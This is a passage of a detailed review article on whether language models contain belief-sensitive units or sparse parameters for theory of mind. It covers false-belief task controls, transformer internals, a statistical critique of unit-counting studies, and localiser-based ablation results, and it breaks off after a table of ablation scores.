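# Belief-sensitive neurons and sparse parameters behind theory of mind in language models

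## False-belief tasks and the parts of a language model that can be tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to someone and to predict behaviour from them. Psychologists often test for it with a false-belief task, a story about a character whose belief no longer matches reality, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard version, for young children, in 1983. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now pass many of these tasks, and some researchers have looked for the parts of the models that produce the answers. Some report that a small share of a model's internal units responds differently to stories about true and false beliefs. Others report that changing a few weights in every hundred thousand damages a model's answers about what characters think.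 A model may need these same units and weights to keep track of any text, so neither result shows by itself that it has a compact module for reasoning about minds. Separating the two possibilities requires care in choosing the stories and in defining what counts as a part of the model.

### The keys story and its controls

In a typical story that Wu, Guo and colleagues wrote for *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out to exercise. While he is out, his wife Linda moves the keys to the key cabinet. James comes back and wants his keys. The model then completes two sentences, one about where the keys are (the key cabinet) and one about where James will look for them (the drawer). Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer task.

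A model could answer "drawer" without tracking what James believes, by naming the place where the keys started or whichever place does not hold them now. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore gave every story three true-belief controls, which are closely matched versions in which the character's belief is correct. Wu and colleagues' stories use the same design.

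| Version | What happens | Keys are in | James will look in | A shortcut that fails here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Linda moves the keys while James is out | cabinet | drawer | Name the place where the keys are |
| No transfer | Linda finds the keys and leaves them | drawer | drawer | Assume that anyone who has been away is wrong |
| Informed protagonist | Linda moves the keys while James is out, then calls and tells him | cabinet | cabinet | Name the old place if James was out during the move |
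| Present protagonist | James watches Linda move the keys | cabinet | cabinet | Name the old place unless someone tells James the new one |

The controls are useful only when scored together with the original task. A model that always names the real location of the keys gets every control right and fails only the false-belief version, so it would average 75% across the four versions on the question about James. A model that always names the starting place would average 50%. Kosinski counted a task as solved only when the model got all 16 completions right, so neither strategy could solve one. The 16 completions included a reversed copy of all four versions, with the two containers swapped, so that associating keys with cabinets could not help.

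Wu and colleagues' no-transfer control is weaker than its counterpart in Kosinski's battery because the story never mentions the cabinet, which leaves the drawer as the only container a model could name. Kosinski's version mentions both a box and a basket, and the second character takes the cat out of one, plays with it and puts it back.

The other common format is the unexpected-contents task. Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." She reads the label but does not look inside, so she should believe that the bag holds chocolate. The story uses "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so a model cannot succeed by counting words. In the correct-label control, Sam still cannot see inside but her belief is right, so a model fails if it assumes that anyone who cannot see the contents must be mistaken. In the open-container control, Sam looks inside before she reads the false label,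 so repeating the label gives the wrong answer. GPT-4 passed this control with less certainty than the others, choosing popcorn in 88.5% of completions. In the informed-protagonist control, a cousin tells Sam what the bag contains, so a model fails if it infers a false belief whenever a bag is closed and its label is false.

These additions lowered scores considerably. GPT-3-davinci-003, a model from November 2022, solved 90% of Kosinski's original tasks, 60% after he revised the stories at his reviewers' suggestion, and 20% when it also had to pass the controls. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75%. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should add further controls, such as ones for associative learning, much as animal behaviour researchers have done.

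### What passing shows

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave 192 passages to 41 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. For each passage, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the object's old and new locations, and tested whether the balance shifted when the character was absent for the move. It did in 14 models. The models chose the right location 56.4% of the time on average, and the best models 74.5%, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.7% for attentive people. Larger models did better. So some models' predictions depend on what a character could have witnessed, but the results don't show how the models arrive at them. The researchers also warn that models may use shortcuts and that the task may not isolate theory of mind even in people.

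Two things limit what can be concluded from the gap between models and people. The sample excluded the closed frontier systems, so the results don't set an upper limit on what current models can do. The human figure comes from an earlier experiment, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). Trott, Jones and colleagues kept 613 of its 1,156 online participants, and excluded most of the others for failing attention checks. If they had dropped only the answers that named neither location, human accuracy would have been 73.1%.

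The 2026 study also found that both people and models favoured the old location more when the final sentence read "John thinks the book is in the" than when John went to look for the book. The effect in people was near the middle of the range for the models, which suggests that ordinary word statistics could produce it. Some of a model's success on false-belief stories may therefore come from the verb "thinks".

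Failures are no easier to interpret. Tomer Ullman rewrote the popcorn story with a transparent bag, so that Sam no longer has a false belief, and GPT-3-davinci-003 failed versions like this. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, links such errors to the inference that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. A model could lack that knowledge and still track beliefs well once told who saw what. The same ambiguity arises when a researcher causes the failure by damaging the model.

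### Activity, weights and attention

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector. In Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion weights, each list has 4,096 entries. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it, so the list works as a running total. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls it by its standard name, the residual stream, though "running vector" is plainer. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. The model's answer in the story about James depends on whether "drawer" gets a higher probability than "key cabinet".

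A unit is one coordinate of the model's internal activity at a given layer, and its value changes with the text. A weight is a number set during training, and it stays the same whatever the text. Researchers can record units while a model processes a story, but to learn anything from weights, they have to work out how the weights affect the activity.

Each layer contains two blocks, and the attention block is the one that carries information between tokens. Without it, the position where James's answer is due would hold no trace of the drawer. The block consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. For a token at position $i$, a head proceeds as follows:

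1. It multiplies the running vector at $i$ by the query matrix, which gives a query $q_i$, and multiplies the vectors at $i$ and at every earlier position $j$ by the key matrix, which gives the keys $k_j$.
2. It takes the inner product of the query with each key, a number that is large when the two are long and point in similar directions. It divides by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$ and converts the results into shares that add up to one: $a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})$.
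3. It multiplies the running vectors at those positions by the value matrix and averages the results according to the shares.
4. It multiplies the average by the output matrix and adds the product to the running vector at $i$.

The query and key matrices determine which tokens contribute, and the value and output matrices determine the content of each contribution. Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position (rotary position encoding). Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever its content (an attention sink).

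The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It multiplies the running vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result back to the running vector. Ferrando and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the numbers that come out of the nonlinear function. A neuron acts as a pattern detector that is strongly active when the running vector resembles its input weights. It then adds a fixed vector to the running vector in proportion to its activity. In models such as Llama, the block has three matrices, called Gate, Up and Down. These and the four attention matrices are the seven kinds that Wu and colleagues altered.

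### Why a coordinate of the running vector is not a neuron

The nonlinear function sets a neuron apart from a coordinate of the running vector. Suppose that a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ and then by a matrix $W_2$, with nothing in between. Anyone can insert a rotation $O$ after the first step and undo it in the second:

$$xW_1W_2 = (xW_1O)(O^{-1}W_2)$$

In a network with only linear stages, rotating the numbers passed between two stages and then undoing the rotation leaves the output identical. Every intermediate coordinate may have changed, so no individual coordinate is special. This no longer holds when a function acts on each number separately, because rotating before the function and undoing the rotation afterwards gives a different result. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single neurons are more likely than single coordinates of a linear stage to mean something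 on their own.

The running vector does not quite behave like the linear case, though in theory it should. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic confirmed in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that real models favour particular coordinates. They provisionally traced this to Adam, a common training procedure that rescales the adjustments to each weight separately. A selective coordinate could therefore be partly a by-product of the training procedure.

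The meaning of "neuron" also varies between papers. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) counts rows and columns of the query, key and value matrices as neurons, while other papers use the word for coordinates of the running vector. A claim that some percentage of neurons responds to beliefs therefore means little without the paper's definition.

### Four claims that need different evidence

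Discussions of this research often fail to distinguish four claims: a unit's activity differs between conditions, beliefs can be decoded from many units, damaging a part lowers performance, and a part does only this job.

If a unit is more active, on average, in false-belief stories than in true-belief ones, the difference may come from James's belief or from the wording. In the original story, Linda moves the keys while James is out, and in the present-protagonist version he watches her, so a unit that responds to verbs of seeing would also show a difference. Comparing averages can also miss a unit that encodes James's belief perfectly. For example, a unit might have activity +1 whenever James thinks the keys are in the cabinet and −1 whenever he thinks they are in the drawer. Its average would be zero across the false-belief story and its reversed copy, and also zero across the present-protagonist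 story and its reversed copy, so the comparison would show no difference.

In decoding, a researcher trains a simple classifier to predict what a character believes from the activity of many units, then tests it on stories it has not seen. Success shows that the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use that information. The classifier is added by the researcher and can rely on anything in the activity that correlates with the answer.

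To find out whether a part of a model affects its answers, researchers have to interfere with that part. Ablation silences chosen units, usually by setting their activity to zero or to an average, while perturbation overwrites chosen weights. If performance drops more than it does after equal damage to randomly chosen parts, the model relied on the damaged part in some way. A null result is harder to interpret, because other parts may carry the same information.

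A drop in performance does not by itself show that the damaged part is specific to beliefs. That also requires evidence that the model keeps its other abilities. In the false-belief task, the obvious comparison is the sentence about where the keys really are. A model that gets this wrong as well can probably no longer follow the story. Even if it gets this right, the question about James may simply be harder, and general damage tends to affect the harder of two questions first. Showing specificity therefore requires comparison tasks that are similarly difficult but involve no beliefs.

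### Three senses of "sparse"

"Sparse" can mean involving few units, few weights or few directions. A direction is a fixed combination of units, and a single direction may involve every unit.

In a simple example, two units each have activity 3 in false-belief stories and activity 1 in true-belief stories. On a graph with one axis per unit, the two kinds of story are at (3, 3) and (1, 1), so they differ along a single diagonal direction that involves both units. Silencing one unit, by setting it to zero, shortens the distance between the points from about 2.8 to 2 but leaves them perfectly distinguishable. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the whole difference on one new coordinate and leaves the other at zero. This reduces the number of "belief-sensitive units" from two to one without changing the information.

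If a difference of length 1 is spread evenly over 4,096 units, each unit shifts by only 1/64, about 0.016. Testing one unit at a time could easily find nothing, but a decoder that adds up the small shifts might separate the stories without trouble. Models may also store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. In that case, one unit contributes to many directions.

Wu and colleagues report effects from perturbing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters. In a model with eight billion weights, that would still be 80,000 weights, and changing even one can have widespread effects. For example, a single weight in a query matrix links one coordinate of the running vector to one coordinate of the query, so changing it can alter that query coordinate at every token of every text, including texts that have nothing to do with beliefs.

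## Recording units that respond to true and false beliefs

Belief-sensitive units are units whose activity differs statistically between true-belief and false-belief stories. The claim that language models contain them began as a comparison with the human brain. Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, adapted stories that Jamali and Williams had earlier played to neurosurgery patients. They gave the stories to 16 open models and counted the belief-sensitive units. In the larger models, they found these units in the middle and later layers, making up at most 6.3% of a layer. They recorded activity without altering the models.

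### The recordings in patients

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, recorded 212 neurons in 11 patients who were awake during surgery for deep brain stimulation. The neurons were in and around the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that imaging studies had linked to reasoning about other people. In one false-belief story, you and Tom see a jar on the table, and after Tom leaves you move it to the cupboard. The patient then had to say where Tom thinks the jar is. In the true-belief version, you open the jar but leave it on the table.

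For each neuron, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish true-belief from false-belief trials using the firing rate during the question, and tested it on held-out trials. They then repeated this with the labels shuffled among the trials to measure how accurate a classifier would be by chance. They counted a neuron as selective if its classifier's accuracy with the real labels fell within the top 2.5% of the shuffled results. Forty-nine neurons (23%) met this criterion, compared with about five expected by chance.

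The jar moves in only one of the two versions, so a neuron could distinguish them by responding to the move rather than to Tom's belief. Two controls address this. In the first, you photograph the jar, then either move it or leave it in place, and the patient has to say where the jar is in the photograph. The photograph can be out of date, as a belief can, but nobody is mistaken. Only 11 of the 49 neurons also distinguished these two versions, and classifiers trained on the belief trials scored 50% on the photograph trials, the level expected from guessing. In the second control, Tom watches the move through the window, so the jar moves but his belief is true. The neurons distinguished this version from the false-belief one with 77% accuracy, close to the 78% for the standard comparison.

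The 2023 study of language models has no photograph condition. In some of its true-belief stories, the character watches the change, but the researchers did not analyse these stories separately.

### The same comparison in a language model

The models were tested on 38 pairs of stories, for a total of 76 trials. Each pair has a true-belief and a false-belief version, with the same number of words and the same final question. The paper reports story lengths of 81 to 191 words, but the printed examples all have fewer than 30, so the reported figures are probably character counts.

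The models came from the Falcon, LLaMa, Pythia and GPT-2 families. Six had 12 billion weights or more, and ten had 7 billion or fewer. Other developers had fine-tuned several of them for chat or step-by-step reasoning, so the large and small models differ in more than size.

Jamali and colleagues first tested whether the models could answer questions about the stories. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as "Charles will look for the wallet on the", and compared the scores the model gave to "counter" and "floor" as the next word. Most models could barely do the false-belief task, whose internal basis the study set out to find. Average accuracy across the models was 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The worst model scored 26%. The best, a LLaMa model with 33 billion weights, scored 69%, or about 26 of the 38 stories. The models did better on the true-belief stories (68%)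 and on questions about the facts (70%). Accuracy fell to 47% with the story removed and to 55% with its words in random order, so the models needed the story.

For the recordings, the researchers used the questions the patients had heard, such as "Where will Charles look for his wallet?" They took the running vector at the input and after every layer, and averaged each coordinate over the question's tokens. A unit here is one of these coordinates, not a feed-forward neuron. Because the question is the same in both versions, any difference in a unit's average must come from the story before the question.

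That gives 76 numbers for each unit, 38 per kind of story. To compare them, Jamali and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which looks only at the order of the numbers. Suppose that a unit has activity 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 in four false-belief stories, and 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in four true-belief stories. Ranked from lowest to highest, the false-belief stories take places 4, 6, 7 and 8, which add up to $R_F = 25$. The true-belief stories take places 1, 2, 3 and 5, so $R_T = 11$. With $n_F = n_T = 4$:

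$$U_F = n_F n_T + \frac{n_F(n_F+1)}{2} - R_F = 16 + 10 - 25 = 1, \qquad U_T = 16 + 10 - 11 = 15$$

The test statistic is the smaller of the two, here 1. This means that the true-belief story has the higher activity in only one of the 16 possible pairings of a false-belief story with a true-belief one (0.5 against 0.3). If activity were unrelated to story type, the false-belief stories would be equally likely to occupy any four of the eight ranks. There are 70 such sets of ranks, and four of them give a statistic of 0 or 1, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. This unit narrowly misses the researchers' threshold of 0.05.

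With 38 stories of each kind there are 1,444 such matches, and a unit passes when there are about 533 exceptions or fewer. A unit that only just passes is higher for one kind of story in about 63% of the matches, compared with 50% for a unit that does not differ at all. Because this difference is small, calling such a unit "tuned" to false beliefs would overstate its selectivity.

The share of units that passed peaked at 6.3% in layer 25 of Falcon-40b and at 5.6% in layer 19 of a LLaMa model with 30 billion weights. Few or no units passed in the first eight or nine layers of either model. Jamali and colleagues compared models using the layer with the highest share in each. These peak shares averaged 3.9% in the larger models and 0.6% in the smaller ones.

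The researchers see a parallel with the brain in the pattern over layers, since early sensory areas also show little activity related to theory of mind. But the design of the test guarantees that the number of belief-sensitive units starts low. The question's tokens have the same vectors at the input whatever the story was, and information about the story reaches them only as attention brings it in, layer by layer. Any difference between two stories, even a difference in the weather, would be absent at the input and could appear only later. The researchers also remark that the layers with many such units are next to each other. This is also expected, because each layer adds to the running vector it receives and so passes on most of what was there.

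### Why 5% is the wrong chance rate

At a threshold of 0.05, a test should raise a false alarm for about 5% of the units that do not respond differently to true and false beliefs. In the early layers of Falcon-40b, however, no units passed, although 5% of a layer with several thousand units would be hundreds. The true rate of false alarms must have been far below 5%, at least in those layers. The larger models' average of 3.9% in their best layers therefore does not show that Jamali and colleagues found nothing.

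The reason is that the stories come in pairs and the U test does not use the pairing. A unit may be more active for stories about wallets than for stories about apples, for reasons unrelated to belief. Write its activity in one version of pair $p$ as $s_p + e$, where $s_p$ is the part that both versions share and $e$ is the rest, and let $\rho$ be the fraction of the variance that comes from $s_p$. If belief makes no difference, the shared part cancels out when one compares the two groups, because every pair contributes one story to each. The test, however, assumes 76 unrelated stories and expects the full variation. The difference it sees then varies less than expected, by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, and the false-alarm rate is roughly

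$$P\left(|Z| > \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With $\rho = 0$ this is the familiar 5%. With $\rho = 0.5$ it is 0.6%, and with $\rho = 0.8$ about 0.001%. (The formula is exact for comparing the means of normally distributed values, but the U test behaves in much the same way.) The two versions of a story share their question and most of their words, so $\rho$ is probably high for many units. Against a chance rate of 0.6%, an average of 3.9% would look impressive.

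The same property makes the test miss real differences. Suppose a unit has activity 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in six true-belief stories and exactly 0.5 more in each false-belief partner. The U test gives a p-value of 0.70 because the shift is small compared with the spread between stories. A paired test based on the direction of each change would give p = 0.03, because all six changes would be in the same direction by chance in only 2 of 64 cases. A paired test might well identify many more belief-sensitive units in the same recordings.

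A low average rate of false alarms does not rule out a large share of units passing by chance, because units are not independent of each other. In a layer of 8,000 independent units, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the share that passed would almost always lie between 4.5% and 5.5%, and a share of 10% would be virtually impossible. If the units instead formed 20 independent groups of 400, and all the units in a group passed or failed together, the average would still be 5%, but two or more groups would pass by chance in about a quarter of experiments, bringing the share to 10% or higher. Real units fall somewhere between these extremes, and the paper provides no evidence of where.

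Choosing the best layer after seeing the results adds a further bias. The highest of many values tends to be high even when there is no real effect, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. This could explain part of the rise from 0.6% to 3.9%, but probably not most of it, because neighbouring layers strongly resemble each other.

Jamali and colleagues describe no correction for multiple tests. The usual one, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 8,000 units would require a p-value below 0.00000625. Such a correction is the right tool for saying which particular units differ. For the share of units that differ, what matters is a trustworthy chance rate, and one could obtain it by shuffling labels within pairs:

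1. For each of the 38 pairs, toss a coin. On heads, swap the labels "true belief" and "false belief".
2. Repeat the whole analysis with the new labels: a U test for every unit in every layer, then the share in the best layer.
3. Do this a thousand times or more. There are $2^{38}$ possible labellings, about 275 billion, so there is no risk of running out.
4. Count how often the shuffled labels give a share as high as the real one.

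Shuffling labels within pairs preserves the differences between stories, the correlations between units and the choice of the best layer, so the chance rate reflects all three. It needs no new recordings. The 2021 study shuffled labels for its neurons, though not within pairs, so it is odd that the later paper reports no label shuffling.

As a control, the researchers instead shuffled the words of each story, left the question intact and counted again how many units passed the test. In the larger models, significantly fewer units passed than with the intact stories (p = 0.002). The smaller models showed no significant difference (p = 0.16). Since the scrambled texts went through the same test, this is decent evidence that the units in the larger models are not all false alarms. Shuffling the labels would give stronger evidence, because scrambling the words also changes how the model processes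 the text. Activity may differ more or less between two scrambled stories than between two intact ones, which would change the rate of false alarms.

### Why 6.3% and 23% are not comparable

Jamali and colleagues note that the share of selective units is considerably lower in the models than in the brain, but the two percentages are hardly comparable.

The 23% for neurons and the 6.3% for model units come from different tests. A neuron counted as selective if a classifier using its activity predicted held-out trials better than 97.5% of classifiers with shuffled labels, while a model unit only needed activity that differed between the two groups of stories with a p-value below 0.05. The 23% is a share of all the recorded neurons, which were whichever ones lay near an electrode in a region the researchers had chosen in advance. The 6.3% comes from the best layer of the best model, chosen after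 the results were known. Neurons are also physical cells, whereas a model unit is one coordinate of a running vector, and rotating the vector's axes can change how many coordinates are selective.

Both percentages also depend on the amount of data. With 38 stories of each kind, and leaving the pairing aside, a unit's activity must shift by about two thirds of a standard deviation for a U test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation equally often would have taken around 1,600 stories of each kind. If a model spreads the difference thinly over many units, the share that passes will grow with the number of stories, perhaps until it includes most of the layer. A figure such as 3.9% is therefore the share of units with a shift large enough to show up in 76 short texts, not a measure of how concentrated the encoding is.

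### What else differs between the stories

Even a perfect chance rate would only establish that the units distinguish true-belief stories from false-belief ones. They may be responding to some other difference, since the stories in the three pairs printed in the paper appear to differ in more than belief.

| Story | False-belief version | True-belief version | Reality | What the character expects |
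|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewelry box | Mary puts fish inside while her son isn't looking | Mary puts jewelry inside and her son sees it | Differs: fish or jewelry | Same: jewelry |
| Apple | Wind blows the apple down after Ned leaves | Ned sees the wind blow the apple down | Same: on the ground | Differs: tree or ground |
| Wallet | The wallet falls on the floor | Nobody touches the wallet | Differs: floor or counter | Same: counter |

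In two of the three pairs, the physical facts also differ between the versions, while the character's expectation stays the same. The wallet falls in one version and stays on the counter in the other, so a unit that registers falling objects would respond differently to the two even if Charles were not in the story.

A unit that registers only whether something in the scene is out of place, such as fish in a jewelry box, an apple off its tree or a wallet on the floor, would be active in all three false-belief versions but only one of the true-belief versions. If the other 35 pairs had the same mix, this unit would favour the false-belief stories in 83% of the matches (counting ties as half), well above the 63% needed to pass. Shuffling the words would not rule it out either, because a scrambled story no longer conveys that anything fell. A model needs to detect such things to follow almost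 any text.

Difficulty is another possible cause. The patients did equally well on true and false beliefs, but the models scored 68% on one and 52% on the other. A unit whose activity reflects the model's uncertainty about the next word could therefore also pass.

Trott and colleagues used better stories, in which the object moves in both conditions and only the character's presence differs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) match the conditions even more closely in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. If she sees only Anna, her belief about the colour is false, and if she sees only Ben, it is true. The two versions can consist of exactly the same words, with "Anna" and "Ben" exchanged in the last sentence, and the cup ends up red in both. Steele and colleagues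 also vary who paints first, so that a model cannot succeed by repeating the last colour. They used these stories to study directions in a model's activity rather than single units, but the U test could also be run on them.

Even with matched stories, a difference between true and false beliefs may reflect something broader than belief. Sahin's undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on matched stories about beliefs and photographs. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an earlier belief or photograph still matched the world, and affected the model's answers in both cases. In patients, by contrast, most belief-selective neurons did not distinguish accurate photographs from outdated ones. The thesis covers heads in one model and did not directly test the units reported in 2023,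 but its results are a strong reason to include a photograph condition.

### Decoding and the causal claim

Besides testing units one by one, Jamali and colleagues trained a decoder on all the units of a layer together. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each unit's activity by a coefficient and adds up the results, with a penalty on large coefficients. They trained it on 75% of the trials and tested it on the rest, keeping both versions of each story in the same set, and repeated this with 100 random splits. They then averaged the results over all layers of a model.

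| | Models of 12b and above | Models of 7b and below |
|---|---|---|
| Units that passed the U test, best layer | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy of the decoder, average over layers | 75% | 67% |

Falcon-40b had the highest decoding accuracy, at 81%. With shuffled words, the average over all models fell to 55%. Decoding accuracy is stronger evidence than the unit counts because a decoder that succeeds on stories it has not seen must rely on a difference that recurs across stories. Testing thousands of units separately can make some appear sensitive to beliefs by chance, but a large number of units cannot make a decoder succeed on new stories by chance.

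In the best layers of the smaller models, almost no single unit passed the U test, yet the decoder could still tell the two kinds of story apart two times out of three. The signal it used was apparently spread over many units, with too little in each for the U test to detect. These same models answered the false-belief questions, such as where Charles will look for his wallet, at or below the level of guessing. A model's activity can therefore differ between the two kinds of story even when the model cannot answer such questions correctly.

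The decoder's task was also narrower than the paper's phrase "others' beliefs" suggests. It predicted whether a story belonged to the true-belief or the false-belief group. It did not predict what the character believes, such as whether Ned thinks the apple is on the tree or on the ground, which a model needs in order to answer. The 2021 study did decode some information about the content of beliefs. The researchers used the neurons' activity to predict which of six categories, such as food or containers, the believed item belonged to, with 64% accuracy when they compared one category with the rest (guessing gives 50%).

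Decoding cannot test whether the units' selectivity has a causal relationship with the model's performance, though the paper's methods section presents it as a way to examine this. The researchers did not silence any units to see whether the model's answers would change. In neural networks generally, a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

A second argument in the paper has a similar problem. The units that passed differed more between the two kinds of story on trials that the decoder classified correctly (by 0.60 standard deviations) than on trials it got wrong (0.25). Jamali and colleagues take this as a sign that the units predict the model's performance on theory of mind. But the decoder uses those same units, so we would expect it to be right more often on trials where they differ more. In the patients, the researchers sorted trials by whether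 the person answered correctly, and decoding accuracy was 72% for right answers and 56% for wrong ones. The equivalent for a model would be to sort the stories by whether the model itself answered correctly, which would test for a correlation with its performance, though not for causation.

Models with a larger share of belief-sensitive units also tended to score higher on false beliefs. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to the models that did better than chance and got an exponent of 6.1, with a stated uncertainty of 4.4. On that curve, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 69% corresponds to about 3 times the share of units, or anywhere from 1.4 to 7 times within that uncertainty. Larger models are better at nearly everything, so nearly anything that grows with size would correlate with false-belief accuracy. Four of the six larger models are also LLaMa derivatives, so the effective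 sample is smaller than the number of models.

### Studies since 2023

No direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Nobody has published a count of the same units with labels shuffled within pairs, or repeated the unit-by-unit test with better stories. The 6.3% figure therefore rests on one analysis of 38 pairs.

Studies using other methods support some of these findings. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, trained decoders on models of different sizes and added control tasks to rule out spurious correlations. Decoding of other people's beliefs improved with model size and fine-tuning, consistent with the 2023 trend, but was sensitive to changes in the prompt. Steele and colleagues cite an earlier finding from the same group that information about what is really the case appears in the earliest layers, while information about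 what the character believes appears only at intermediate depth. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested attention heads with more statistical rigor than the unit counts, using 100 random splits of the data and a Bonferroni correction. Some heads in Mistral-7B still predicted a character's belief with more than 75% accuracy. None of these results concerns single units, so they support the presence of belief information in the models but neither confirm nor contradict the reported percentages of responsive units.

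Language models have also given weak answers outside the 2023 stories. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) covers several sizes of Pythia, one of the original four model families. Every model in that study did best when the character knew as much as the observer.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that one could potentially take the 2023 result as "suggestive evidence" that models represent beliefs in a way that mirrors neurons in the brain. They also distinguish between giving the same answers as people and arriving at them by the same computation. For example, a robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot passes the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising anything. Similarly, a brain and a language model can both contain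 units that respond differently to two sets of stories, yet compute the answer in entirely different ways, so the 2023 result is little more than suggestive.

Later researchers who selected units to silence did not start from the 2023 list. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (2025), for example, contrasts 10 false-belief stories with 10 stories about outdated photographs. This rules out the moving wallet as an explanation, because both kinds of story involve a record that no longer matches the world. But it also selects different units. A unit that is equally active for true and false beliefs and inactive for photographs could pass this test, but it would fail a comparison of true with false beliefs.

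## Silencing units selected by theory-of-mind stories

Silencing units can test whether a model's answers depend on the ones that respond to beliefs, which recordings alone cannot show. The main studies to do this chose the units with a functional localiser, a method from brain imaging that compares responses to two sets of stimuli. Silencing the chosen units usually lowers a model's scores, but silencing other units often lowers them nearly as much.

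### How a functional localiser works

A region with a given function does not lie in exactly the same place in every brain, so neuroscientists locate it in each person separately. They look for the places that respond more to stimuli that need the function than to similar stimuli that don't. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to language models. For theory of mind, they used the stories that neuroscientists use, 10 about false beliefs and 10 about "false photographs", in which a photograph, map or text shows something that is no longer the case. The procedure has six steps:

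1. Give the model each story with a true-or-false question, and record the running vector after every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, which makes 131,072 units.
2. Average each unit's activity over all the tokens of a text. This leaves 20 numbers per unit, one for each story.
3. Compare the two groups of ten with a t-test.
4. Rank the units by their t-values and take the top 1%, which is 1,310 units in this model.
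5. Set those units to zero while the model takes a theory-of-mind test.
6. Repeat step 5 with the same number of other units, for example randomly chosen ones.

The t-value is the difference between the two average activities, divided by the uncertainty in that difference:

$$t = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{p}}{\sqrt{s_b^2/n_b + s_p^2/n_p}}$$

Here $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the unit's average activities in the belief and photograph stories, $s_b^2$ and $s_p^2$ are the variances, and $n_b$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of stories. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 in the belief stories and 0.5 in the photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. Its t-value is 0.3/0.134, or about 2.2.

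That would not normally get the unit into the top 1%. Even if no unit responded differently to the two kinds of story, about 1% of them would have t-values above 2.55 by chance, and step 4 would select these because it always selects 1%. The selection is therefore not evidence of specialised units. That evidence would have to come from silencing the selected units and finding that it does more harm than silencing the units in step 6.

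The control stories determine which units the localiser can find. In one belief story, the Garcia family leaves a tied game because of rain, and the game resumes and ends 5–3 while they are on the subway. In one photograph story, which serves as a control, books from the early 1900s describe a country's prosperity, and then a plague ruins its economy. The family's belief and the books are both out of date, but only the belief is in somebody's mind, so the localiser is meant to select units that respond to mental content rather than to whether a belief is true. But the photograph stories also have no human characters, so the localiser could also select units that respond to any mention of people.

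### A clear result for language, a mixed one for theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues first tried the method on language in general, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. It worked in all ten models they tested. In Gemma-2B, silencing 46 selected units (0.125% of the total) lowered the average score on three language benchmarks from 69.7% to 45.4%, while silencing 46 random units left it at 69.5%. With 1% of its units selected this way and silenced, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", whereas with a random 1% silenced it still produced "the lazy dog".

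These units are clearly important, but they are not specialised for language in the way a brain region can be. People with damage to the brain's language regions can often still do arithmetic and reason about other minds. The researchers point out that a language model receives every task as text, so it can't do any task without its language units.

For theory of mind, the researchers tested ten models of up to 13 billion weights on ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in which somebody moves an object. In 231 questions, the character was absent for the move and should expect the object in its old place. In 389, the character was present and should expect it in the new place. They found evidence of specialised units in only four models: Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the selected units lowered accuracy on the false-belief questions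 from 81% to 65%, while silencing random units lowered it to 77%.

Averaging the published results over all ten models makes the evidence look weaker still:

| | Intact | Selected 1% silenced | Random 1% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief questions | 61.7% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| True-belief questions | 68.1% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Average of the two | 64.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |

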